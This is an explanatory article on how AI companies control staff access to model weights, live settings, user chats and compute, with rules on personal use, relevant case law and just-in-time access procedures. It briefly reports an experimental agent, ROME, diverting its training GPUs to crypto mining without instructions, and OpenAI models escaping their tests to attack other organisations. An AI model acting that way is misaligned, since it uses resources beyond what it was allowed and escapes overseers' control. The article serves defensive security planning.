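# Staff access to AI systems and the personal use of operational systems by administrators

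## Who can reach what inside an AI company

Staff access, in an AI company, means the permissions that let employees and contractors read, run or change the systems the company uses to train its models and serve them to the public. Every company needs to grant some access, because staff have to restart training runs that fail at night and investigate complaints about harmful answers. The same permissions would let them copy the model or read users' conversations, so companies try to control who holds the permissions and for how long, and to keep a record of their use.

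An operational system is one that serves users, trains models or supports either, as opposed to a test or office system. An administrator is an employee or contractor whose account can change an operational system or read what it holds. This includes many people who would not call themselves administrators, such as a support agent who can open a customer's chat. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee, contractor or partner, and whatever their intent. Privileged access is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as reading other people's data or changing settings. Computers grant access by checking a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given account. A thief who has one can therefore reach whatever the account's owner could.

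### The five things staff can reach

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Engineers who train models or load them onto servers need access to the weights, as do researchers who alter a model or study its internals. Most other staff do not, even if they use the model all day, because they can query it without handling the weights. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to what companies should tell regulators, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for separate counts of the people who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it (train it further) and those who can access its weights.

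The main risk of access to a model's weights is theft. RAND, a US research institute, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The company can no longer filter requests to the stolen copy or switch it off, and the thief can train away its refusals. The size of the weights offers some protection because large files take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take a little more than nine days to transfer over a connection capped at 10 megabits a second, but only about two and a quarter hours at a gigabit a second. In May 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for weights, along with two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an action.

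Live settings are tiny by comparison, and changes to them can take effect at once. They include the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to a deployed model and comes before any user's message, and the switches that control which safety filters run on which traffic. Product engineers need to edit these settings, as do the on-call staff who undo bad changes. One edit can alter the answers every user gets, so someone with a political or commercial motive could bias them without training anything. A person working in a hurry could also turn off a filter by mistake.

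Users' conversations contain details of illnesses, debts and lawsuits, as well as other companies' secrets. Support agents have to open a chat when a customer complains about it, abuse investigators have to read suspicious ones, and engineers sometimes need a real example to reproduce a fault. Misuse of this access mostly harms users, who may never learn that anyone read their chats. An employee could read a former partner's conversations, for example, or sell those of a well-known person.

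Researchers need large blocks of computing power on the clusters of specialised chips that train and run models, and the engineers who manage a cluster need authority over who gets them. Mild misuse wastes money and delays a colleague's work. Misuse is more serious when it involves a powerful model. An insider who can start jobs on the cluster may be able to run such a model there at scale, without smuggling anything out. Delaney and colleagues treat this kind of insider misuse, whether to carry out a large cyberattack or to develop a biological weapon, as a separate harm from the theft of weights.

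Almost every technical employee needs access to internal code and documents, which show how the company builds its models. That knowledge is harder to secure than the models themselves. According to a second RAND report, it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, which a cap on bandwidth does not prevent. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article carried by The Star, cites two people familiar with an incident in early 2023. They said a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but never entered the systems that house the AI. An insider with permission to change code, as well as read it, could corrupt the code that trains the next model or the data that goes into it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage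 could compound over time and be difficult to detect.

### Malicious, careless and incidental conduct

A malicious insider intends harm. A clear example is an engineer who copies model weights onto a private drive for a rival company that has promised them a job.

A careless insider causes harm without intending it, or makes it possible for somebody else to cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company pays outside workers to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use switched off the filters that should block help with biological weapons in these conversations. The same flag switched off the logging. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside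 vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic conceded in its report that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired someone with bad intentions. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone set the flag maliciously.

Incidental use means using a work system for something other than the work it was provided for, without intending harm. For example, an engineer who has permission to run jobs on the cluster might use it to train a hobby project over a quiet weekend.

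This third kind of conduct uses the same permissions as the first and can leave the same traces, which makes it difficult to leave to the personnel department. An audit log, the record of who did what to which system and when, might show that a researcher's account loaded a model onto sixteen chips at 23:40 on a Saturday and ran it until noon on Sunday. The researcher may have been finishing an experiment, amusing a friend, or working out how to run the model for a paying stranger. Delaney and colleagues break insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. The hobbyist and the thief have the same means and opportunity, and the log entry cannot establish their motives. Users can be required to enter a reason, but a thief can enter a false one.

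Anthropic's clean-up after the filter failure gives some idea of the scale of this sorting problem. The company used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, about 5% of the total, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So some 95% of the flagged transcripts came from people who were, as far as anyone knows, doing their jobs, and most were cleared because of their source rather than their content. Private use makes such sorting harder because it adds activity that no assignment explains. Where many engineers run hobby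 projects, an engineer caught in the early stages of a theft also has a believable excuse.

Some cases cannot be classified from the known facts. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could reach models including Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, with no biological filters blocking their requests. Unassigned use might sound incidental on its own, but they exploited a flaw to get the key. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data, and their purpose is not public. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report breaches of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established", which seems right here because someone with worse intentions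 could have exploited the same flaw.

### Why internal models carry risks of their own

Insiders' access matters more because they often work with stronger models than the public can use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic internally used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and even then released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

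Delaney and colleagues think that the internal-only period has been getting shorter, and they cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5. This is weak support, because three weeks is how long METR, an outside evaluator, had the model before release. OpenAI's own staff may have had it longer, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Later events suggest otherwise. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system that it had no plans to release and that, SiliconANGLE reported, it uses heavily. How far ahead such a model is depends on the measure. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above its predecessor, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3%, a gap that the blogger thezvi (2026) highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

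The size of the gap matters because Delaney and colleagues would have companies judge an internal model by whether it adds meaningful risk to what people can already do with public systems, rather than by whether it is harmless. A stronger model can fail that test, and so can a model no more capable than the public one if it lacks the public one's restraints.

Companies deliberately make helpful-only models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and keep them for internal testing. Evaluators need them because they can't learn much about what a model knows about a virus if it refuses to discuss it. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people write virology protocols, and tested other versions on influence operations. The contractors in the filter case had models with ordinary refusal training but without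 the separate filters that inspect the conversation. Each of these setups removes one layer of protection, and a person who can reach a helpful-only model with its filters off faces neither layer.

The internal model is therefore both more useful to a malicious insider and more worth stealing. Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that defending against "sophisticated insiders" required security investments beyond what it had achieved.

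Outsiders can check little about who has access to what inside an AI company. Researchers, journalists and millions of users can find faults in a public model, but only the company's staff and people it invites can use an internal one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that California's law on frontier AI requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for information on how a company uses its models, but that neither specifies what a company must disclose about internal deployments. They propose that developers state roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior those employees are, and which uses the company prohibits. Because details of safeguards can help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, they suggest publishing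 summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties.

### The case of OpenAI's code

AI companies officially disclose so little about internal access that much of what the public knows comes from the press. The fullest recent account is a Reuters investigation from November 2026, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub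 and Slack, widely used services for code and staff messages.

The same five people said that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, expressed a similar view under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These accounts describe priorities and don't show who could open which file. A New York Times investigation, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), has stronger evidence, from e-mails, that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing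 had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule.

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo holds neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of the unnamed sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts describe a large shared repository, and both can be true if the weights were stored separately while much of the knowledge about how to build them was in the shared repository. Claims about how much an ordinary engineer could read, and how much of that remains readable, rest on the unnamed sources and the company's word. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the warnings alone do not show that any leak resulted, and that nobody has shown a link between these practices and the case of the OpenAI engineer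 charged in October over a hidden recording device.

There is independent evidence that one staff account could give access to the repository. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum to its internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. They compromised employees' ChatGPT accounts, then reached the repository through one employee's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped without reading the source code, so the episode confirms that the route worked but doesn't show how much it exposed.

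Shared code lets engineers work across projects without asking permission at each boundary, and Reuters credits the companies' relatively open research habits with helping them recruit and encouraging creative work. New controls also take engineering time. One unnamed person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI came close to confirming this on 2 November, when it said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). A sprint is temporary, and OpenAI has not announced when the next one will begin.

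## Setting the rule on personal use and spotting personal jobs on shared computers

A written rule on personal use can keep a thief from using a hobby project as an excuse. If nobody may run private jobs on a training cluster, an unexplained job there is a breach whatever the motive, and a reviewer can ask about it without accusing anyone of theft. It is hard to write a rule that people will follow on an ordinary working day.

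### Three ways to write the rule

A total ban is the easiest rule to write. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), a court filing by a Pennsylvania debt collector, reprints an appeals court opinion that quotes the company's ban. Employees could not use company computers "for personal use", and the company would immediately dismiss anyone it caught using a system for anything except collections work. Such a ban leaves no room to argue about what is reasonable, and an employee who has signed it can't claim not to have known the rule.

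Almost everyone breaks a ban on all personal use. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) mentions employees who send a personal e-mail, read the news, check sports scores or pay bills at work. Managers can't punish all of them, and staff may suspect the reasons for choosing some and not others. NRA Group, which had such a ban, sued two former employees over other rules in the same set of policies, on passwords and remote access. They had broken those rules while dealing with an expired state licence that the chief executive wanted renewed that day. Both women alleged sexual harassment at the company, and the appeals court remarked that the timing made the lawsuit look preemptive or even retaliatory. A ban on all personal use gives an employer similar grounds to act against nearly anyone. Read literally, NRA Group's ban even covered the two women's own work,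 since one worked in compliance and the other in marketing.

A "reasonable use" clause allows private use within sensible limits and leaves staff to decide what is sensible. It needs no list of systems and covers situations its drafters did not foresee. It works tolerably well for laptops, because most people have a rough idea of what ten minutes of browsing costs their employer, but few have a similar idea of what using an AI system costs.

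A story from June 2026 shows how weak the evidence on personal use can be. HRKatha's *Employee's $81,000 AI experiment highlights growing need for workplace guardrails* (2026) was one of many reports that an employee of Slash, a San Francisco financial technology company, had used more than $81,000 of AI credits to build a video game. Slash later wrote in *The Tokenmaxxing Epidemic* that the employee had spent less than $200 and had played along with the coverage. Slash offers no invoice to support the lower figure, and it advertises its own company cards with spending controls on the same page. The higher figure is no better supported, since it came from screenshots. In September 2026 another vendor, PointFive, removed what appears to be the same story from Anderson (2026), *AI spending needs visibility, ownership, and controls*, because nobody had established its original source or how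 the sum was billed.

If Slash is right, the reports overstated the cost by a factor of about 400. Slash says hardly anyone could look at the game and confidently call it overpriced. Employees deciding what counts as reasonable use of AI credits would also be guessing. An engineer might sincerely believe that GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, cost nothing to use if they would otherwise sit idle over a weekend.

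Setting a separate rule for each type of system avoids most of this guesswork. Under this approach, the company tolerates private use of office tools, caps private use of AI credits and forbids private use of operational systems. Paying a bill on a work laptop does little harm, and the company couldn't enforce a ban on it. AI credits have a measurable cost, so the company can set a specific limit. On operational systems, private jobs are hard to tell from theft, and a mistake can affect every user.

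The rule by system takes more work to maintain, but for an AI company it is worth it. Someone has to keep the list of systems up to date, and some new tools can change category. An AI coding assistant, for instance, is an office tool until somebody gives it a credential for the training cluster. A strict rule on the cluster also stops engineers from running hobby projects there, which they learn from. A company that values these projects can set aside a separate test machine. A machine with eight GPUs equals only 0.08% of a 10,000-GPU cluster, and it removes the most plausible excuse for running private jobs on the cluster.

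Existing caps on AI spending are a poor guide to how much private use to allow. According to Slash, Uber capped employees at $1,500 a month per tool in June 2026, after using up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. Tesla announced a limit of $200 a week in July. Both caps cover work and private use together. AI use at Uber had cost an average of $150 to $250 a month per engineer, so an average engineer could add well over $1,000 of private use and stay under the cap. A private allowance needs its own label and a much lower limit.

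### When misuse of one's own access is a crime

In the United States, federal computer fraud law gives employers little help in deterring staff from misusing access they legitimately hold. Nathan Van Buren, then a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a state database in exchange for about $5,000. The offer was an FBI sting. He used his patrol-car computer and his own valid login. His department had trained him not to use the database for an improper purpose, which it defined as "any personal use". A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

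The Act makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorisation. Prosecutors argued that Van Buren exceeded his authorisation because he broke an explicit limit on the purpose of his searches. The Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the conviction in June 2021. It held that the offence depends only on whether a person may access a given part of the computer, an inquiry it called "gates-up-or-down". On this reading, an employee commits the offence by getting into a folder they have no access to, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason.

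The Court relied mainly on the Act's wording but also considered the consequences. If every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of employees would be criminals. Guilt could also depend on how an employer worded its policy. One police department might forbid officers to use a database for private purposes, while another might forbid only the private use of information from it. Prosecutors conceded that the Act did not cover later misuse of information, so under their reading the same search would be a crime only in the first department. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that people are entitled to information only when they have proper grounds for obtaining it. His view is closer to how most employers would describe the permission they give, but it would require courts to examine the circumstances of every search.

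If an AI company's support agent has an account that can open any user's conversations and uses it to read a former partner's chats, the agent is in much the same position as Van Buren. The agent has broken company policy but probably hasn't committed this federal offence. If the account could open only the conversations assigned to the agent, getting around that limit could be an offence under the same law. A technical limit can therefore change the agent's legal position as well as prevent the misuse.

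The Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy could itself count as a closed gate. In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in the NRA Group case that, without evidence of hacking through code, an employer can't base a claim under the Act on a current employee's breach of a computer-use policy. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). That refusal sets no national precedent, and the Third Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California, where many AI companies are based.

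California has a broader law. Section 502 of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it an offence to use computer services knowingly and without permission, and it defines computer services to include computer time. This fits a hobby project on a cluster far better than the federal offence, which requires obtaining information, something the hobbyist may not do. Section 502 exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work. It also exempts an employee's unauthorised use of computer services if the use causes no injury or the total value does not exceed $250. "Injury" includes denying legitimate users access to the system.

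A private job on GPUs can quickly exceed that exemption's $250 limit. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for each GPU, running an eight-GPU machine for 13 hours overnight costs $208. The job would pass $250 on its second night and the $950 threshold for heavier penalties on its fifth. Because "or" joins the exemption's two conditions, an employee could argue that a harmless job is exempt whatever it cost. A prosecutor might reply that the job was not harmless if it kept colleagues off a busy cluster. The exemption does not cover more serious conduct, such as disrupting a service. In *People v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal rejected an employee's argument that the section on disruption did not apply to employees, and upheld a four-year prison sentence and an order to repay more than $1.4 million.

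Australian prosecutors have won convictions for look-ups much like Van Buren's. A Department of Home Affairs official who worked with people waiting for decisions on their immigration status also rented out property, often to visa applicants. Between December 2010 and January 2022, she looked up tenants' visa status, passed personal details to friends and warned friends to stop applications that were likely to fail, according to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. She pleaded guilty to unauthorised access to restricted data, unauthorised disclosure of information and abuse of public office. A magistrate sentenced her to 14 months' imprisonment but released her immediately on a promise of good behaviour, and an appeal court cut the term to 12 months in May 2025. The appeal judge said she had used the department's systems as a personal browser.

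Her case differs from Van Buren's in more than the country. She disclosed what she found, and an AI company's engineer would not face a charge of abuse of public office. Because she pleaded guilty, the court also did not have to decide whether a valid login made the access lawful. A closer match is the case of a former tax office employee who, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports, was convicted of unauthorised access to taxpayers' records. The Commission's account mentions no bribe or disclosure. A company with offices in both countries should therefore not assume that the same private search has the same legal consequences in each.

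A company in the United States has to rely mostly on its own policy and technical limits. The Third Circuit suggested that employers turn to breach of contract, fraud, negligence and similar claims instead of the hacking law. NRA Group had brought some such claims, and they failed too. A company that may have to rely on its policy in court needs one that staff have read and signed, and that managers apply to everyone. In California, the policy also helps to establish what the company gave permission for. Advice published on LexBlog, a network of lawyers' blogs, is to state in job descriptions and terms of service that the employer does not consent to non-business access, and to have employees acknowledge this.

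### A short model rule

Applying that advice to every system would bring back the total ban. A company can instead withhold consent only where private use is dangerous. A rule for an AI company might read as follows.

1. **Office tools.** You may use your work laptop and ordinary office software for small private tasks, such as paying a bill, if they don't interfere with your work. Never use an administrator account for them.
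2. **AI credits.** You may spend up to $50 a month of company AI credits on private projects. Use only models that the public can buy, and label the work "personal".
3. **Operational systems.** You may not use these for private purposes at any hour, even when machines are idle. They include training clusters, model weights, unreleased models, live settings and users' conversations. The company does not consent to private use of them.
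4. **Jobs.** Start every job under your own name and its real project.
5. **Exceptions.** Ask the system's owner before you start. Only a written yes counts as permission.
6. **Mistakes.** If you break this rule by accident, tell the security team within one working day.

The $50 is only an example. It would cost a company with 2,000 employees at most $100,000 a month, and probably much less, since many people would never use it. The restriction to public models matters more than the amount, because a few dollars buys enough use of an unfiltered internal model to do serious harm.

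The rule includes the phrase "even when machines are idle" because idle capacity is the excuse for personal use that an engineer is most likely to believe. The written exception gives an engineer with a good reason a legitimate way to proceed, so they don't have to drop the idea or hide it. The disciplinary process covers what happens after someone admits a mistake, but staff need to know in advance that reporting it promptly will count in their favour.

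### What private mining cost

Cryptocurrency mining provides the best figures on personal use of shared computers, because courts and police have had to value both the loss and the gain. Miners run heavy calculations in return for digital coins. Mining on rented or expensive hardware usually loses money, so it appeals mainly to people who don't pay for the computers.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 for data archiving and software support, and he used his access to run cryptocurrency mining software on its supercomputers. He installed and ran 2,903 scripts over a little more than a month. *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* (iTnews) reports the figures from his sentencing as a gain of A$9,422 and a cost of A$76,668. *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (Australian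 Federal Police, 2020) gives similar approximate figures. He pleaded guilty to modifying data without authorisation so as to cause impairment, and served his 15-month sentence in the community, with 300 hours of community service. His use of computing time was therefore punishable under Australian law because of the changes he made to the machines.

In February 2020, a man resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce company in Minnesota. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he used the company's account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers by the hour, to mine cryptocurrency. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota, in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2025), reports that this cost the company over $45,000 and that he sold the cryptocurrency for over $7,000. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, puts his gain at $5,895 and adds that the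 mining ran every day from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m. Unlike Van Buren, he no longer had any authorised access, and he pleaded guilty to computer fraud under federal law.

The table compares the two cases with that of Charles Parks, an outsider who defrauded two cloud providers. The figures for his case come from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*.

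| Case | Cost to the victim | Value mined | Cost per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO contractor | A$76,668 | A$9,422 | 8.1 |
| Former Digital River employee | over US$45,000 | over US$7,000 | about 6.4 |
| Charles Parks | over US$3.5 million | nearly US$1 million | about 3.5 |

BeInCrypto's lower figure for the gain would make the Digital River ratio 7.6, close to the 8 to 1 at CSIRO, but the prosecutors' figure is the better one to use. The costs also differ in kind. Digital River's was money charged for cloud services, while CSIRO's was its own estimate of what the lost capacity was worth, including hardware and software. Three cases can't establish a general ratio, but in each the victim lost several times what the miner gained. A company that judges the seriousness of a private job by the employee's profit will therefore underestimate it, and it can't judge a hobby project that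 earns nothing this way at all.

### Accounting for computing time

CSIRO noticed the man mining cryptocurrency on its systems because he seriously impaired them. A large AI company can't count on a personal job being that disruptive. Someone who used one eight-GPU machine for 13 hours every night, the hours of the Digital River scheme, would take up only about 0.04% of the daily GPU time in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

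- The private job uses 8 × 13 = 104 GPU-hours a day.
- The cluster can supply 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 GPU-hours a day.
- The job's share is 104 ÷ 240,000, or about 0.04%.

Nobody would notice the private job on a graph of total use. An ordinary change of one percentage point in the cluster's daily use would be 2,400 GPU-hours, or 23 times the size of the job. At $2 per GPU-hour, the job would still cost the company more than $6,000 a month.

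The company has to account for each job separately. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. The company can set it to refuse any job that lacks a named person and a project, and to record how many GPUs each job used and for how long. The private job then has to be recorded as 104 GPU-hours a night under somebody's name. AI agents can also start unusual jobs. Tom's Hardware describes in *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* how an experimental agent called ROME diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining without instructions. Jobs that agents start therefore need a responsible person on record too.

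An engineer can get around this by naming a real project for a private job. The scheduler can't detect the false name, but the project's leader often can, so the company should regularly send each leader a list of the jobs charged to their project and ask about any they don't recognise. In a project that normally uses 1,000 GPU-hours a day, the private job would add about 10%, which is much easier to spot than 0.04%. An administrator can also bypass the scheduler by logging in to a machine directly. To find such jobs, the company has to compare the scheduler's records with the activity reported by each machine. A machine that was busy for 13 hours with no job assigned to it needs an explanation. This has to be done for each machine separately, because across the whole cluster the discrepancy would again be hidden by larger ones.

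Quotas limit how much computing time anyone can use before a person has to intervene. Someone hired for data archiving, as the CSIRO contractor was, may need very little. With a quota of 50 GPU-hours a week, a job started on eight GPUs at 6 p.m. would stop at about 12:15 a.m. that night. Researchers need far larger quotas, so quotas work best for support staff and contractors. They don't stop administrators who can raise their own quotas, so a second person should approve those changes.

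Spending alerts are useful where a company rents its computers, but they can miss smaller losses. Digital River lost $45,000 over six months, or about $7,500 a month. If a company usually spends $500,000 a month on cloud services, an alert set for a 10% rise would miss a loss of that size. An alert for any machine without a project label could catch it on the first night. Anderson points out that a budget alert and an enforceable limit do different things, and advises companies to check which one their tool provides. A limit stops the spending even if nobody reads an alert, which matters most for software that keeps running when its owner is elsewhere. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a chief executive whose agent was wasting $1,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use.

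Credits are a further complication for AI companies because no supplier bills them when staff query their own models. Each company has to meter that use itself and set an internal price for it, or the $50 allowance in the model rule means nothing. Anderson's advice to keep allowances, metered use, cost estimates and actual invoices separate also helps here. If the people who first reported on Slash had followed it, they might have asked whether anyone had paid the $81,000.

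The time of day a job runs is weak evidence of personal use on its own, because researchers often start long jobs before they go home and training runs continue through the night. A more useful sign is a regular pattern that doesn't match the work, such as a job that starts at six each evening, stops at seven each morning and belongs to a project whose other jobs run for days. Many such patterns will be innocent, since software starts routine tests on a schedule. If a cluster has 40 of these patterns and each takes five minutes to check with the project's leader, the first review takes less than half a working day, and later reviews need to cover only new patterns.

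Similar checks can find private searches of records, but only if someone examines the logs for the pattern. At Home Affairs, ordinary internal audits missed the official's look-ups for years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department found them through a separate programme that searched for unauthorised access and could retrieve audit results back to 2014. It reported the case in May 2021, more than ten years after the first look-up.

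Leavers are the simplest group, because a former employee has no legitimate jobs to run. The Digital River miner began about ten months after he resigned. He used company accounts, so closing his personal login might not have been enough. When someone leaves, the company must also change any shared passwords and keys they knew. Clearly withdrawing access also strengthens the company's legal position. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to California employment law, describes the case of David Nosal, who conspired with other former employees to get into his old employer's computers. They used the password of his former secretary, who still worked there. The federal appeals court for California upheld his conviction, holding that once an employer has unequivocally withdrawn someone's access, that person may not get in with a borrowed password either.

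## Granting access for a task and taking it back

Permission to use a system often outlasts the need for it. A former employee's working password is an extreme case, but current staff accumulate unneeded permissions too. An engineer who helped another team for a month may still be able to change its servers two years later because nobody had a reason to remove the permission. Permission that stays in force whether or not anyone uses it is called standing access. A company can instead give people access for one task and take it back when the task is over.

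### One request from start to finish

Suppose the servers that run a company's chatbot in one region start returning errors at 2:10 a.m. The engineer on call can see the errors on a dashboard, but her account can't log in to the servers or change them. Her company follows least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the permissions its present task needs. If a thief stole her password overnight, he could view the dashboard but couldn't get into the servers. The rule also guards against slips, since a command meant for a test machine fails if she accidentally runs it on one of these servers. But the company has to decide what permissions every job requires and keep them up to date. Mistakes in that work tend to come to light in an emergency, when an engineer finds that she can't open a file she needs.

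At 2:12 she requests two hours' permission to restart one group of servers and edit their settings, giving her reason and the number of the fault report. A thief can invent a reason, but it has to match a fault that other people can see, and software can refuse any request that lacks an open fault report for that system. Writing the reason takes a minute or two, and people under pressure tend to type "fixing production", which doesn't help anyone who reviews the request later.

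A colleague reads the request and approves it at 2:17. Under two-person approval, an action goes ahead only after a second authorised person agrees. This prevents a malicious engineer from acting alone, and a thief with one stolen password has to deceive the second person as well. The control fails if the two people are working together, or if the second is a new recruit who is afraid to refuse a manager. It also takes more time than any other step. The company has to keep a second qualified person on call, and users go without the chatbot while the engineer waits. She has now spent seven minutes since the alarm getting permission, which makes the outage a quarter longer if the repair takes 28 minutes.

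She immediately gets time-limited access, which is permission for a stated task that expires automatically, in this case at 4:17. The temporary credential works only on those servers and doesn't let her read users' conversations or edit the chatbot's system prompt, which require separate permissions. If someone steals her laptop on Wednesday, the credential will already have expired. Access that expires halfway through a change could leave the servers in a worse state than before, so the system should warn her before the deadline and let her ask for more time.

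While the administrator works, the system records each command under her name and request number. Her colleague approved the request but not each command, so she could use the permission for something else during the two hours it lasts. The record won't stop her, but it lets a reviewer compare what she did with what she asked to do. Recording hardly slows her down, since the extra work falls on whoever has to store and read the record.

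She fixes the fault at 2:45 and closes the request early. The system has to end her existing connections as well as refuse new ones, because a connection she opened at 2:17 might otherwise stay open long after the credential expired. It should also check whether she created any new keys or accounts during the repair, since these would let her back in without a request.

### Why the risk falls by less than the hours

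A company whose 200 engineers all have standing access has 200 × 24 × 365 = 1,752,000 person-hours of access a year. Replacing this with 1,500 two-hour grants a year would cut the total to 3,000 person-hours, a factor of 584, but would reduce the risk by a much smaller factor.

The factor is most accurate for an outsider with a stolen password. With 3,000 hours of access spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, an average of 0.34 grants would be open at any time. A thief who tried a random engineer's password at a random moment would have a 1 in 584 chance of finding that the engineer had access to production. But a patient thief can stay on the engineer's laptop until the next fault and use the access the engineer is then granted.

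Time limits do much less to prevent honest mistakes during necessary work. The engineers probably did about 3,000 hours of this work a year under the old system too, and a wrong setting can still take down the chatbot during an approved repair. If such mistakes make up a tenth of the original risk and the new procedure doesn't prevent them, total risk can't fall below that tenth, however few hours of access remain.

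Any of the 200 engineers can still ask for access, so a malicious one could wait for a real fault and make a truthful request. The harm that engineer could do in two hours then depends on other controls. Over a gigabit connection, the engineer could copy 0.9 terabytes, which is most of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. If the company capped the connection at 10 megabits a second, the engineer could copy only 9 gigabytes. Copying the whole model would then take 112 grants, each with a reason and an approver, while the average engineer asks for seven or eight a year. A time limit is therefore much more useful against theft when the company also limits bandwidth.

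Approvers also get used to saying yes. At 1,500 requests a year, the company's staff would approve about four a day. Nearly all would be honest, and someone who has never seen a bad request will soon stop reading closely. The company can test approvers by occasionally submitting a request they should refuse. It must also protect the access system, because an administrator who can change its rules can give anyone any level of access.

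The procedure takes little working time. At seven minutes per request, plus two for the approver, 1,500 requests take 225 hours a year, or a little over one hour for each engineer. Losing seven minutes during an outage is a bigger problem, and it is why engineers look for ways around the procedure.

### From common practice to a published demand

Large technology companies adopted these controls before AI companies did. Google described a strict version, called Zero Touch Prod, in the 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. Staff ask a tool to make a change instead of logging in to a production server and typing commands. The tool checks the request against its rules, waits for a second person's approval where the rules require it, and makes the change itself. The engineer in the example might be able to restart the servers in one region, but the tool would block an attempt to restart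 every region at once. This ensures that any change a colleague approved is the change that gets made. However, somebody has to build the tools in advance, and an unfamiliar fault may need a change that none of them can make. Google keeps an audited emergency route for such cases.

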